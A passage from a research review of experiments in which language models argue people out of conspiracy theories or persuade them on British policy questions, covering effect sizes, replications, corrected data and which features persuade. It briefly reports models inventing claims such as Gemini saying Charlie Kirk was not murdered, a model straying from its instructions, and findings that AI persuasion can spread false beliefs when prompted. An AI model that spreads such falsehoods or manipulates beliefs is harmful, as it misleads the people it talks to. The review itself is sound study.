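The control group's ratings probably fell because the team had selected people's highest answers, some of which were high by chance. Subtracting that drop leaves a spillover of 6 points, and a difference of 5.3 points remained after two months. The debunking group's ratings fell by only 3.1 points when averaged over all 15 theories, including those the participants had never believed.

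In Study 2, people who had the debunking dialogue became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory and to ignore or argue with other believers. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory didn't clearly change, but few had wanted to do that beforehand.

These are intentions, and the team's one attempt to measure behaviour failed. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory, then asked the participant to sign it. But when crowd workers later judged 404 of the petitions, only about half opposed the theory in the view of most of their raters, so the team rightly discarded the measure. One petition asked a participant who believed that the government was hiding aliens to support more openness about aliens.

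### People who cared most about their theory

If conspiracy theories meet a psychological need, the dialogues should fail with people who are deeply attached to them. Participants in Study 2 rated how important the theory was to their view of the world, from 0 to 8. The effect shrank as importance rose, to 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4) at the top of the scale. The team's other method, which estimates an effect for each participant from all their characteristics together, gave a median of 9.7 points for those who called their theory extremely important.

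A second measure of attachment was how many conspiracy theories a person believed. The top tenth of participants endorsed nearly all of the 15 on the list, and their belief in the focal theory still fell by 9.1 points more than in the control group. The dialogues also reduced belief in politically charged theories, by 10.6 points relative to the control group for fraud in the 2020 US election and 11.8 for COVID-19.

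The team is right that the dialogues moved even committed believers, but perhaps half as far as everyone else. People who trusted AI and public institutions more also changed their minds more. The most committed people in a paid survey may not be very committed. The team acknowledges that it didn't test anyone active in a conspiracy group, and it doubts that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

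### Whether the model's claims were true

An AI that invents its evidence could also be persuasive, so the team hired a professional fact-checker to review one representative conversation on each of 11 common subjects, such as the Kennedy assassination and the moon landings. The checker rated 127 of the model's 128 claims as true and one as misleading, and found no political bias in any of them.

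This is reassuring about GPT-4 Turbo on famous subjects, where the public record is long and others have already written rebuttals. But it covers 11 of more than a thousand conversations, and a conversation can mislead by omission even if every claim in it is true.

Only 1.2 percent of participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The model had the same instructions to argue against these. Belief in them rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but with so few participants the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The team treats the result as a sign that the dialogues may work only against false theories. Comparing theories across the whole range of plausibility gives slightly better evidence for this. Belief in the least plausible theories fell by 16.3 points, and belief in a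 set that mixed true statements with innocuous theories fell by 5.5, which could be chance.

Even so, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that the method can spread false beliefs when someone prompts the AI to do so.

### The errors and the corrected data

After publication, the team learned that some of the article's values were hard to reproduce from their public dataset. They investigated and found that the article's screening criteria did not match those in their analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data.

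The accepted manuscript gives the size of Study 2 as 1,553 people, but the men, women and others it lists add up to 1,407. The lower figure is the number left after removing the 9.4 percent who said the model had summarised their theory wrongly.

*Science* responded with an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to a possible problem while the journal looks into it. The notice was out by 13 June 2026, when the Chinese news site Sina covered it. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had given the journal a corrected analysis, redone from the raw data, and that *Science* was still evaluating it. The team reported that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said that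 none of the findings or conclusions would change.

On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files in their 2024 public data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The files contain 748 screened records for Study 1 and 1,346 for Study 2. Of those 2,094 people, 2,044 have complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The original abstract gave the number of believers as 2,190. The team still says that the conversations reduced conspiracy belief by about 20 percent, that the effect lasted two months, and that it extended to people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

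The correction also resolves a mismatch between the manuscript and the original code. The manuscript describes robust standard errors, a way of calculating margins of error that allows some people's answers to be more scattered than others', but the code used ordinary standard errors for the main results. The correction also uses ordinary ones. The choice mostly affects the width of the confidence intervals, and it hardly matters for the main effect because that effect is so far from zero.

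*Science* does not appear to have published a formal correction as of early December 2026, but one may be coming, because the team has prepared replacement supplementary materials. Losing 7 percent of the sample is very unlikely to overturn a difference of 12 to 17 points. The narrower results deserve more caution until the journal has finished, especially the 5.8-point result among people who cared most about their theory, because its original interval barely excluded zero.

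### Attempts to repeat the result

The largest controlled test to follow the same method targeted beliefs that should be harder to change. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 US adults in January 2025 who endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study shows that the method works with another company's model and another kind of belief, but because Costello, Pennycook and Rand were also on this team, it doesn't show that independent researchers would get the same result.

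One group had a debunking dialogue, and another had a control conversation about working from home. A third group read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, but was given no arguments against it. Belief fell 13.1 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the control conversation, and 9.3 points more than after the warning.

The team expresses the 13.1 points as a 16 percent fall, after subtracting the change in the control group. The equivalent figures from the two earlier studies are 20 and 15 percent, which also subtract the control group, unlike the headline 20 percent. By this measure, antisemitic theories were about as easy to debunk as the assorted theories in Study 2.

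If people had lowered their ratings only because they could see what the researchers wanted, the group that read the warning should have lowered theirs nearly as much as the group that had the dialogue, since the warning made the researchers' view clear. The warning accounted for only about 4 of the 13 points. Some of the other 9 could still come from politeness towards a friendly chatbot, but this is the best evidence so far that most of the change is real.

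The effect lasted less well than in the original study. About a month later, 896 people returned. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, and was now 70.3, so 80 percent of the drop remained. The team's preferred method, which measures how well each person's immediate change predicts their change a month later, gives only 49 percent. The team attributes most of the loss to a decline in the control group's belief over that month, rather than to people in the debunking group returning to their old views.

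The dialogues had no clear effect on participants' overall favourability towards Jews. Among the 266 participants who viewed Jews unfavourably at the start, favourability rose by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. The effect on belief was weaker in the most antisemitic and most conspiratorial participants, as it had been in the original study for those most attached to their beliefs.

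There is less independent evidence. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. This is encouraging because Nyhan is not part of the original team, but he gave no sample sizes or effects.

The original team also put their chatbot on a public website, debunkbot.com, and gave the new data from its visitors to another researcher, Justin Dollman. His *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) calls the result a replication. More than 30,000 people visited the site in the first few months, although most left without finishing a conversation. Of those in the analysis, 61 percent were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23 percent reported no change and 17 percent were more certain.

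These visitors had come to try out a debunking bot, and nobody assigned them to a control conversation, so we can't tell from the figures how much the dialogue changed their minds. They were also an unusual group. Of those who gave their politics, 68 percent leaned Democratic, and more visitors had a doctorate than had stopped at a high school diploma. Six percent rated their belief at zero both before and after, so the conversation couldn't have lowered it. The data do add evidence from people who weren't paid to take part, and most of them also moved in the expected direction.

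### No comparison with equally good evidence

Dollman also tried the chatbot, discussing the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, and found it too willing to let the believer direct the conversation. It answered each point in turn but never made a case of its own. It did best when Dollman stopped giving reasons and asked for the single piece of evidence most damaging to the theory. One conversation proves little, but a chatbot that only answers a person's own reasons may leave out the strongest evidence against their theory.

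We can't tell from the original experiment whether that is so, because the control conversation differed from the debunking dialogue in subject, aim, evidence and use of the participant's reasons. The 20 percent is the combined effect of all these differences.

Separating the effect of the person's own reasons from the effect of a good general argument would take a third group. The model in that group would receive the focal belief but not the person's reasons or rating, and would be instructed to make the best general case against the theory. The published results are compatible with belief in that group falling by 20 percent, which would mean the reasons added nothing, or by only 5 percent.

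Some indirect evidence suggests that a believer's own reasons matter. Rabb and colleagues counted the claims that participants made in support of each antisemitic theory. For the Great Replacement, the idea that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, 112 people discussed the theory, and 60 percent of the claims were each made by only one person. The share was between 31 and 53 percent for the other five theories. No leaflet could answer all of those claims. But people can drop a belief without hearing an answer to every reason they gave, if the general case against it is strong enough, and they may have made up some of their reasons on the spot to answer a survey question.

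The transcripts don't show whether tailoring the arguments to each believer's reasons made them more persuasive, either. The team had GPT-4 Turbo rate its own side of the conversations, and it judged that 83 percent made extensive use of evidence for alternative explanations. Nobody systematically checked those ratings. Even if accurate, they show only that the model relied on evidence, which a generic rebuttal would also do. A chatbot built before ChatGPT to defend the safety of genetically modified food persuaded people no better than a list of the same arguments.

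A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the dialogue with different features. Showing each participant the replies that the model had written to another believer in the same theory would be a stricter test of whether it matters that the replies address the participant's own reasons. The evidence would be equally detailed and well explained, but it would answer somebody else's reasons. Neither of the two original studies included a group like that.

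## Which parts of a tailored dialogue change minds

The debunking dialogue could have changed minds through its evidence, its courtesy, its several rounds of conversation, or a partner that people might have taken for a neutral machine. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested versions of the dialogue that each changed one feature. Belief still fell as far in every version except the one in which they forbade the model to use evidence or reasoning.

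All of these versions kept the participant's own reasons, so we can't tell from them whether the evidence had to be tailored. Later experiments test this more directly by adding people's values to the prompt or by replacing the dialogue with a list of facts.

### Seven changes to the debunking dialogue

The team's first study followed the original procedure with GPT-4 and 1,290 American believers. One group had the original dialogue as a baseline, and each of the other seven had a version with one change.

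| Change | People | Fall in belief | Difference from baseline (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 333 | 10.9 | |
| The model aims to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) |
| The model keeps its replies as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) |
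| Participants expect a debate with the AI | 131 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) |
| The rated statement omits the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to +6.1) |
| Participants rate their belief before elaborating on their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to +3.4) |
| The model may not use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

The falls are in points on the 0 to 100 scale. A plus sign in the last column means belief fell further than in the baseline, after adjusting for people's initial belief. A credible interval is a range with a 95 percent chance of containing the true difference, according to the team's statistical model.

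In the original study, the AI summary that participants rated often included the evidence they had cited, so a lower rating could mean that they had given up one piece of evidence while still believing the theory. When the summary left the evidence out, belief fell just as far, so people do seem to have become less sure of the theory itself. In this version, the model still received their evidence and responded to it.

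The team made most of the other changes to test whether the dialogue's effect depends on the AI seeming neutral, friendly or thorough. People who knew that the AI was trying to change their minds changed their views about as much as people who didn't, and so did people who expected a debate. But the groups were small, so the team had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. Friendliness could account for a quarter of the effect and the team could have missed it. We can be fairly confident only that none of these features accounts for most of the effect.

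### What the ban on evidence removed

Under the ban, the model still told participants that their theory was false and tried to persuade them, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of these conversations, it asked the participant in its first message to think about the people caught up in the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

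Belief still fell by 3.8 points, although an earlier version of *Just the facts* described the result as a null effect. Some of that drop may have happened anyway, because this first study had no control conversation. Rabb and colleagues got a similar drop of 4 points just by warning people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

The other changes probably made so little difference because they left the evidence in place. When the team asked GPT-4 to be brief, it cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 on average but kept two-thirds of its factual claims. It mostly dropped rapport, such as validating the participant's feelings and looking for common ground. The instruction to inform rather than persuade had much the same result. Belief fell at least as far in both groups, so the dialogue seems to work without much rapport.

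The team also used GPT-4o to rate the model's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies. Belief fell 4.9 points further for each standard deviation of extra evidence and rebuttal, which is roughly the gap between an average conversation and one in the top sixth. Citing sources and experts was associated with a further 3.2-point drop. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear relationship with belief change. However, the study did not assign these strategies at random, and a model may find more evidence to cite against theories that are easier to debunk.

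The ban also removed the tailoring, because it covered reasoning. To answer the believer who thinks that too many Americans profited from 9/11, a model has to reason about what profit proves. So we can't tell from the result whether believers need an answer to their own reasons or just good evidence about the theory. The team acknowledges that the ban removed several things at once, including specific facts and citations, and suggests that future experiments vary how personal the evidence is separately from how much of it there is.

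Participants' own explanations don't settle this either. Those whose belief had weakened mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, including how well they fitted what the participant had said. Those whose belief hadn't changed complained of shallow arguments, insufficient evidence or bias. But people can probably describe what a message said more reliably than they can identify which part of it changed their minds.

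### One message instead of a conversation

In a second study of 903 believers, the team switched to GPT-5.2 and gave some participants a single tailored message instead of the dialogue. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after a control conversation.

The message had an estimated 79 percent of the dialogue's effect (interval 58 to 101 percent), with both effects measured against the control conversation. People dropped out of the dialogue more often than the message (5.1 percent against 0.8 percent). If everyone who dropped out had kept their old belief, the dialogue would have lowered belief by 12.5 points and the message by 10.3, or 82 percent as much.

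In argument-level tailoring, a model can answer both the reasons a person wrote down before the conversation and the objections they raise during it. Most of the change comes from the first reply, and answering later objections seems to account for perhaps a fifth of the effect, and possibly none of it.

Participants who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as everyone else. Perhaps the AI addressed their reasons for believing it, which the usual rebuttals had missed. Or it may have explained the usual rebuttals better. Giving participants messages written for other believers in the same theory could have helped show which explanation is right, but the team didn't try that here.

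### Adding a person's values to their reasons

In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested whether a model that already knows someone's reasons for a belief is more persuasive when it also knows what that person cares about. Before the 2024 US election, they ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election.

The team compared an "information-tailored" dialogue with a "values-tailored" one. The two prompts were almost identical, although the names suggest that one dialogue worked from evidence and the other from values.

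| In the system prompt or opening message | Information dialogue | Values dialogue | Bare denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's rating of whether fraud changed the 2020 result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI summary of the person's own fraud claim, and their confidence in it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person's written explanation, as if they had just sent it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An instruction to persuade "based on their own reasoning" | Yes | Yes | No |
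| An AI summary of the person's values | No | Yes | No |
| A ban on evidence and reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |

The values summary came from an earlier question that participants answered in their own words. The model had instructions to tailor its arguments to these values "organically", without making it obvious that it had seen them. The values dialogue also included everything in the information dialogue, so the comparison measures what values add to reasons rather than which of the two persuades more.

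Only the first experiment included the values dialogue. In that experiment, participants' confidence in their own claim fell 4.1 points more after the information dialogue than after the bare denial. It fell 2.2 points more after the values dialogue than after the bare denial, but this difference could be chance. The 2.0-point difference between the information and values dialogues could also be chance. Its standard error is 1.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from values increasing the fall in confidence by 0.8 points to values reducing it by 4.7.

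Even at the favourable end, the effect of adding values is 0.8 points, only a fifth of the information dialogue's effect over the bare denial. The team also asked participants how likely it was that fraud had changed the 2020 result. The most favourable figure for values on that question is 1.2 points, compared with 3.7 for information. This is fairly good evidence that an extra paragraph about values doesn't help much when the model already has the person's reasons.

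The experiment leaves several other possibilities open. A model given people's values but not their reasons might have done better than one given neither, because it would have had nothing else to work with. The model could also have inferred people's values from their written explanations, in which case the information dialogue already used them. The participants were all Republicans with a shared grievance, so their values may have been too alike for tailoring to make much difference. No group received good general evidence about the 2020 election, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reasons themselves.

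The abstract reports that both dialogues reduced confidence compared with the bare denial and with a control dialogue on an unrelated topic. The evidence for the values dialogue is weaker than this suggests, because the first experiment had no control dialogue. A model that pools both experiments estimates the reduction at 4.3 points for the values dialogue and 5.5 for the information dialogue, but the 4.3-point figure depends on comparing people in different experiments.

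In the second experiment, the information dialogue lowered confidence in the person's claim by 4.4 points compared with a conversation about cats and dogs, while the bare denial hardly changed it. This matches the result of the ban in *Just the facts*, though the belief and the participants were different.

All of these effects are much smaller than the 12 to 17 points found in the original conspiracy study. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, from the University of Maryland, is more pessimistic, concluding that brief factual rebuttals, even personalised and civil ones, rarely change beliefs that rest on distrust or that people hold with great certainty. It also reports that the language model strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so the study may not be a fair test of what such dialogues can do.

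### A dialogue against a fact sheet

The closest thing to a test of tailored against untailored evidence is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited Americans within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and again after the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They wanted to know whether a chatbot could debunk theories so new that nobody had yet gathered the evidence against them.

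Of the 789 people in the Trump experiment, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the event, and the main results concern them. The Kirk experiment, which the team preregistered, had 1,042 such believers. Half of each sample had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini. A quarter argued with the model about cats and dogs. The remaining quarter read a short reminder that accurate information matters and then a fact sheet of 15 checked facts about the event, with citations to news organisations.

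| | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fall in belief in the person's own theory, dialogue against cats and dogs | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| The same, dialogue against fact sheet | 5.6 (1.5 to 9.7) | 6.5 (3.4 to 9.5) |
| Extra fall in belief that "there is a cover-up or conspiracy", dialogue against fact sheet | 3.2 (−0.04 to 6.4) | 5.9 (3.6 to 8.2) |

The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that the fact sheet, a list of true and relevant facts, lowered belief by only about 1 point more than talking about pets. A conversation that used such facts lowered belief by about 7 points.

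Tailoring shouldn't get credit for the whole gap, because the dialogue had other advantages over the fact sheet. In the Trump experiment, for example, the model's instructions included the death of a spectator, Corey Comperatore. The model could point out what that death implied to someone who thought the shooting was staged. Someone reading a list of 15 facts has to find the one that bears on the theory and work out what it implies. People also spent 6.9 minutes on average in the dialogue and were asked to reply, which probably kept their attention on the subject.

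The single-message result suggests that the back-and-forth accounts for only a small part of the gap. The rest could come from the arguing, the tailoring or both, and these experiments can't separate them. If the dialogue's other advantages helped at all, tailoring contributed less than the full 6 points.

The belief measure may also have favoured the dialogue, because people rated a summary of their own theory, which the dialogue addressed directly and the fact sheet might not have mentioned. When everyone was asked the same question about a cover-up, the dialogue's advantage over the fact sheet narrowly missed statistical significance in the Trump experiment but held up well in the Kirk experiment.

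Dropouts are another concern in the Trump experiment, where 32 people quit during the debunking dialogue and none quit while reading the fact sheet. The team counted those who quit as not having changed their minds. Under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out, the dialogue's advantage over the fact sheet could be zero. The Kirk results hold under the same assumptions, so they deserve more weight.

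Both events happened after the models were trained, so the team had to supply the facts. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, Gemini still generated claims that Kirk had not been murdered. The team kept these conversations in its main analysis, and leaving them out did not substantively change the immediate results.

The Trump dialogues also give some reason to doubt that facts alone change minds. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives that week. Compared with debunking dialogues about older theories, a larger share of Gemini's sentences urged caution about what was not yet known, asked questions or recommended credible sources, and a smaller share offered evidence and logic. Belief still fell, but only by about half as much as in the GPT-5.2 study. Pointing out that a theory has no evidence is still a form of reasoning, and the ban in *Just the facts* would have ruled it out.

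The team returned to both groups later to see whether they had become more sceptical in general. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had taken part in the dialogue were less likely to think that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52). After the Kirk experiment, the dialogue made no clear difference to beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. Neither follow-up can be used to judge the effect of tailoring, because the team combined the fact-sheet readers with the people who had discussed pets.

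### When the partner seems human

People might also defer to a chatbot because they think it is impartial or unusually well informed. If so, the same words should persuade less when they seem to come from a person. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. Each named either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief with little evidence behind it, and an AI argued against it. The researchers described the AI, at random, as either an AI tool or a human expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone.

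The conversations lowered confidence in both kinds of belief, with no significant differences between the versions. In the GPT-4 debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side, but they were guessing what it was. Here the researchers assigned the label at random, and it made no clear difference. This favours the explanation that a good argument makes people suspect they are facing an AI.

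However, the human in this experiment was presented as an expert, so the result doesn't show that the same arguments would work as well from a stranger or a relative. The label could also have had a small effect that wasn't statistically significant.

Attitudes to AI seem to matter somewhat. *Just the facts* pools three experiments with 2,594 people who rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. But people with low trust still moved 10.7 points more than the control group, so most of the effect doesn't depend on trusting AI.

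### Belief from one message to the next

All of these experiments measure belief only before and after a conversation, so they don't show what happens in between. Moore and colleagues built a research platform called PersuasionTrace to record that. In their 255 conversations, GPT-5 tried to persuade a different person each time. In the standard version, participants rated their agreement with the proposition again after every message from the model.

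The researchers used a program to group 84 of these belief histories by the shape of their curves. The 44 people in one group ended up only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on a 100-point scale. The other 40 moved about 44 points. They made most of that movement early in the conversation, then drifted partway back and settled.

This fits the finding that one tailored message produces most of the effect of a whole dialogue. It also makes the average misleading, since a mean shift of about 23 points would describe hardly anyone in either group. The two groups differ mainly in how far people moved overall, and the researchers say they would need more data to distinguish subtler patterns. Asking for a rating after every message may also have changed how people responded, perhaps by encouraging them to stay consistent. The propositions were debating topics, such as whether social media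 makes people stupid, so we don't know whether conspiracy beliefs change in the same way.

The team used the recordings to check whether language models can stand in for people in persuasion research, which would make experiments on tailoring far cheaper. Ordinary simulated participants changed their views more when the persuader only repeated that the proposition was true, or false, than when GPT-5 argued with them. Real believers in the election experiments barely responded to bare denials. A method that persuades simulated people may therefore succeed for reasons that don't apply to real people.

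### How some participants resisted

Ratings also don't show what people objected to. Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed the public transcripts of the original conspiracy study by combining statistical modelling with a close reading of how participants argued with the chatbot. Resistance was central among those most invested in their theories. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) includes the close reading and some of the participants' words.

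Several participants treated the chatbot as a naive person. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Another thought the chatbot couldn't detect nuance and that it believed whatever it had read. A third was less willing than the chatbot to accept official government sources as proof of transparency.

Wardle and colleagues argue that experiments treat the chatbot as the same stimulus for everyone, even though one person may take it for an expert and another for a corporate mouthpiece. If researchers don't measure these impressions beforehand, they may credit the arguments with effects that depend on what people think of the chatbot.

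The criticism of the designs is fair, but the evidence from the human label and from people with low trust in AI suggests that such impressions aren't the main cause of the average effect. They could still matter a great deal for the people who resisted. The transcripts can't show whether someone rejected the arguments because the chatbot seemed gullible, or called it gullible because they had already decided to reject them.

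The objection about government sources is harder to address with argument-level tailoring than a mistake about jet fuel. The participant doubts the evidence because of where it comes from, so another official report only gives them more of what they already distrust. A reply to this objection would have to explain why those sources should be believed in this case, or offer evidence that doesn't depend on them.

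## A large test of what personal information adds in political conversations

Unlike the debunking teams, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly chose half of their participants and withheld those people's own reasons from the model. They ran enough conversations about British politics to measure small differences. Conversations without personal information moved people's opinions by about 8.5 percentage points, and adding it moved them a further 0.43 points on average.

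The team ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025. In all, 42,357 people took part, but the sample size is 76,977 because people who joined more than one study were counted once for each. Participants talked to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions, for example that Britain should lift the two-child cap on benefits or that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public.

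### Three ways to use what the model knows

In Study 1, which used the simplest method, the model was given the person's starting score and written reasons in the prompt and told to tailor its replies to them. The model in the generic arm did not see the score or reasons. In both arms, the model's goal was to persuade the person to support the position, or to support it more strongly if they already agreed.

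In Study 2, the team also fine-tuned two of Meta's open Llama models, which means they trained the existing models further to imitate selected examples. They chose 9,270 conversations from Study 1 in which people's opinions had shifted more than expected, given their starting opinion, the issue and their demographics. About half of the examples included the person's opinion and reasons, so the models could learn to use that information persuasively.

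The third method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The team built it by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be. Each time a participant wrote something, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent only the one the reward model scored highest.

In the personalised arm, the reward model used the person's opinion and reasons, along with their age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they thought the issue was. For example, if the chatbot were arguing for high-speed rail with a woman who opposed it because her village had lost its bus service, the reward model could choose a draft that explains what the railway would do for villages over one about journey times between cities.

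### Eleven small estimates

The team estimated the effect of personal information separately for each combination of study, type of model and training method. Each row of this table compares models that had the information with the same models without it, trained the same way.

| Study and models | Method | Gain from personal information, in pp (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, ten open models | Prompt only | 0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
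| Study 1, three models as released by their developers | Prompt only | −0.06 (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| Study 1, second conversation, GPT-4o | Prompt only | 0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| Study 2, two Llama models | Prompt only | 0.25 (−0.43 to 0.93) |
| Study 2, two Llama models | Fine-tuning | 0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) |
| Study 2, two Llama models | Reward model | 0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| Study 2, two Llama models | Fine-tuning and reward model | 0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
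| Study 2, three OpenAI models | Prompt only | −0.20 (−1.55 to 1.16) |
| Study 2, three OpenAI models | Reward model | 0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
| Study 3, three OpenAI models and Grok-3 | Prompt only | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.42) |
| Study 3, three OpenAI models and Grok-3 | Reward model | 0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

The average estimate, weighted by precision, is 0.43 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Counting everyone who dropped out as unmoved lowers it to 0.41. The gain is therefore small but probably real.

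Hackenburg and colleagues write that the effect never exceeds 1 percentage point. That is true of the best estimates, but several of the intervals around them go higher, and one reaches 2.17. The average is much better established than the estimate in any single row.

The 11 estimates in the table vary about as much as we would expect by chance if the true gain were 0.43 pp in every row, so we can't tell from them which method is best. The Llama results suggest that personal information helps most when a reward model chooses the replies, but the Study 3 results suggest the opposite.

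The table gives a rough idea of what a person's reasons add by themselves, because the models in Study 1 received only the opinion and the reasons. Averaging Study 1's three rows in the same way gives 0.36 pp. The average for Studies 2 and 3, where the models also had the nine other facts, is 0.49 pp. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the studies also used different models. No group received the nine facts without the reasons, so the studies don't test trait matching alone.

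The result shows that giving the model a person's reasons before the conversation starts adds little. It does not show that argument-level tailoring itself adds little, because people in the generic arm could still give their reasons during the conversation, either unprompted or when asked, and the model could then respond to them.

### Compared with other ways to persuade

Several other changes had larger effects than personal information, but these were all much smaller than the 8.34 pp effect of the basic prompt, which only told the model to be persuasive.

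| Change | Gain, in pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Give the model personal information | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Use ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Ask for facts and evidence instead of using the basic prompt | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Have a reward model choose the replies (Llama models) | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| Hold a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 (1.45 to 4.43) |
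| Use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |
| Hold a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65) |

Asking the model for facts increased persuasion about five times as much as giving it personal information, and it took only a paragraph of instructions and no data about anyone. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 pp even though they were probably about the same size and mainly differed in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. A campaign that wanted to change minds would gain more by choosing a more persuasive model than by buying voter profiles.

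It could do both. The team used machine learning to predict how persuasive each conversation would be, based on the model, the prompt, the training and the personal information. In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, people moved 15.9 percentage points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that small effects can matter when they reach many people, but a persuader would first have to get all those people to talk politics with a chatbot for several minutes. The team doubts that many would do so outside a paid survey.

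### Conversation against a single message

The single messages in the table were about 200 words long. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 pp and GPT-4.5's moved them 6.9 pp, each roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. (The article describes GPT-4o's 2.94 pp gain from conversation over a single message as 41 percent, but 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1.) In the GPT-5.2 debunking study, the single message had a somewhat larger share of the dialogue's effect, 79 percent, but that study involved different beliefs and models.

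The advantage of conversation over reading a message did not last. When the team surveyed Study 1 participants again a month later, those who had talked politics with GPT-4o were still 3.2 pp closer to its position than the control group, and those who had only read its message were 3.0 pp closer. The margins of error are more than a point either way, but the gap had clearly shrunk. The published estimates of the gain from personal information cover only the survey taken straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether that gain lasts.

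### Why facts did better than listening

The team randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies and measured each conversation's information density by counting its checkable claims. In Study 3, models told to provide facts and evidence made an average of 21.8 claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 under the basic prompt. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion.

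Two of the strategies themselves tailored the conversation to the person. In deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, the model had to ask open questions about the person's views and show that it understood them before making its case. In moral reframing, it had to find out what the person valued and present the position in those terms. Deep canvassing did 1.53 pp worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, and moral reframing did 0.78 pp worse. In Study 3, models using either strategy made only about two checkable claims per conversation.

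A likely explanation is that listening left the model less room to present evidence, even if it learned a lot about the person. Similarly, in the debunking experiments, the dialogue worked about as well when the model dropped most of its rapport-building but kept most of its facts. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that deep canvassing may work better when a human does it, for instance because people see an AI as less empathetic.

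The number of claims may not be the cause of the differences in persuasion. The team randomised the strategies, and each strategy changed the tone, the order and the kind of argument as well as the number of facts. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion is 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the three studies, information density accounts for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasion, leaving more than half to other factors.

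The importance of facts may also explain why personal information added so little. This fits Hackenburg and Margetts's suggestion that the best case for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. The team thinks its results support theories that people differ only a little in how they respond to a given message.

### The cost in accuracy

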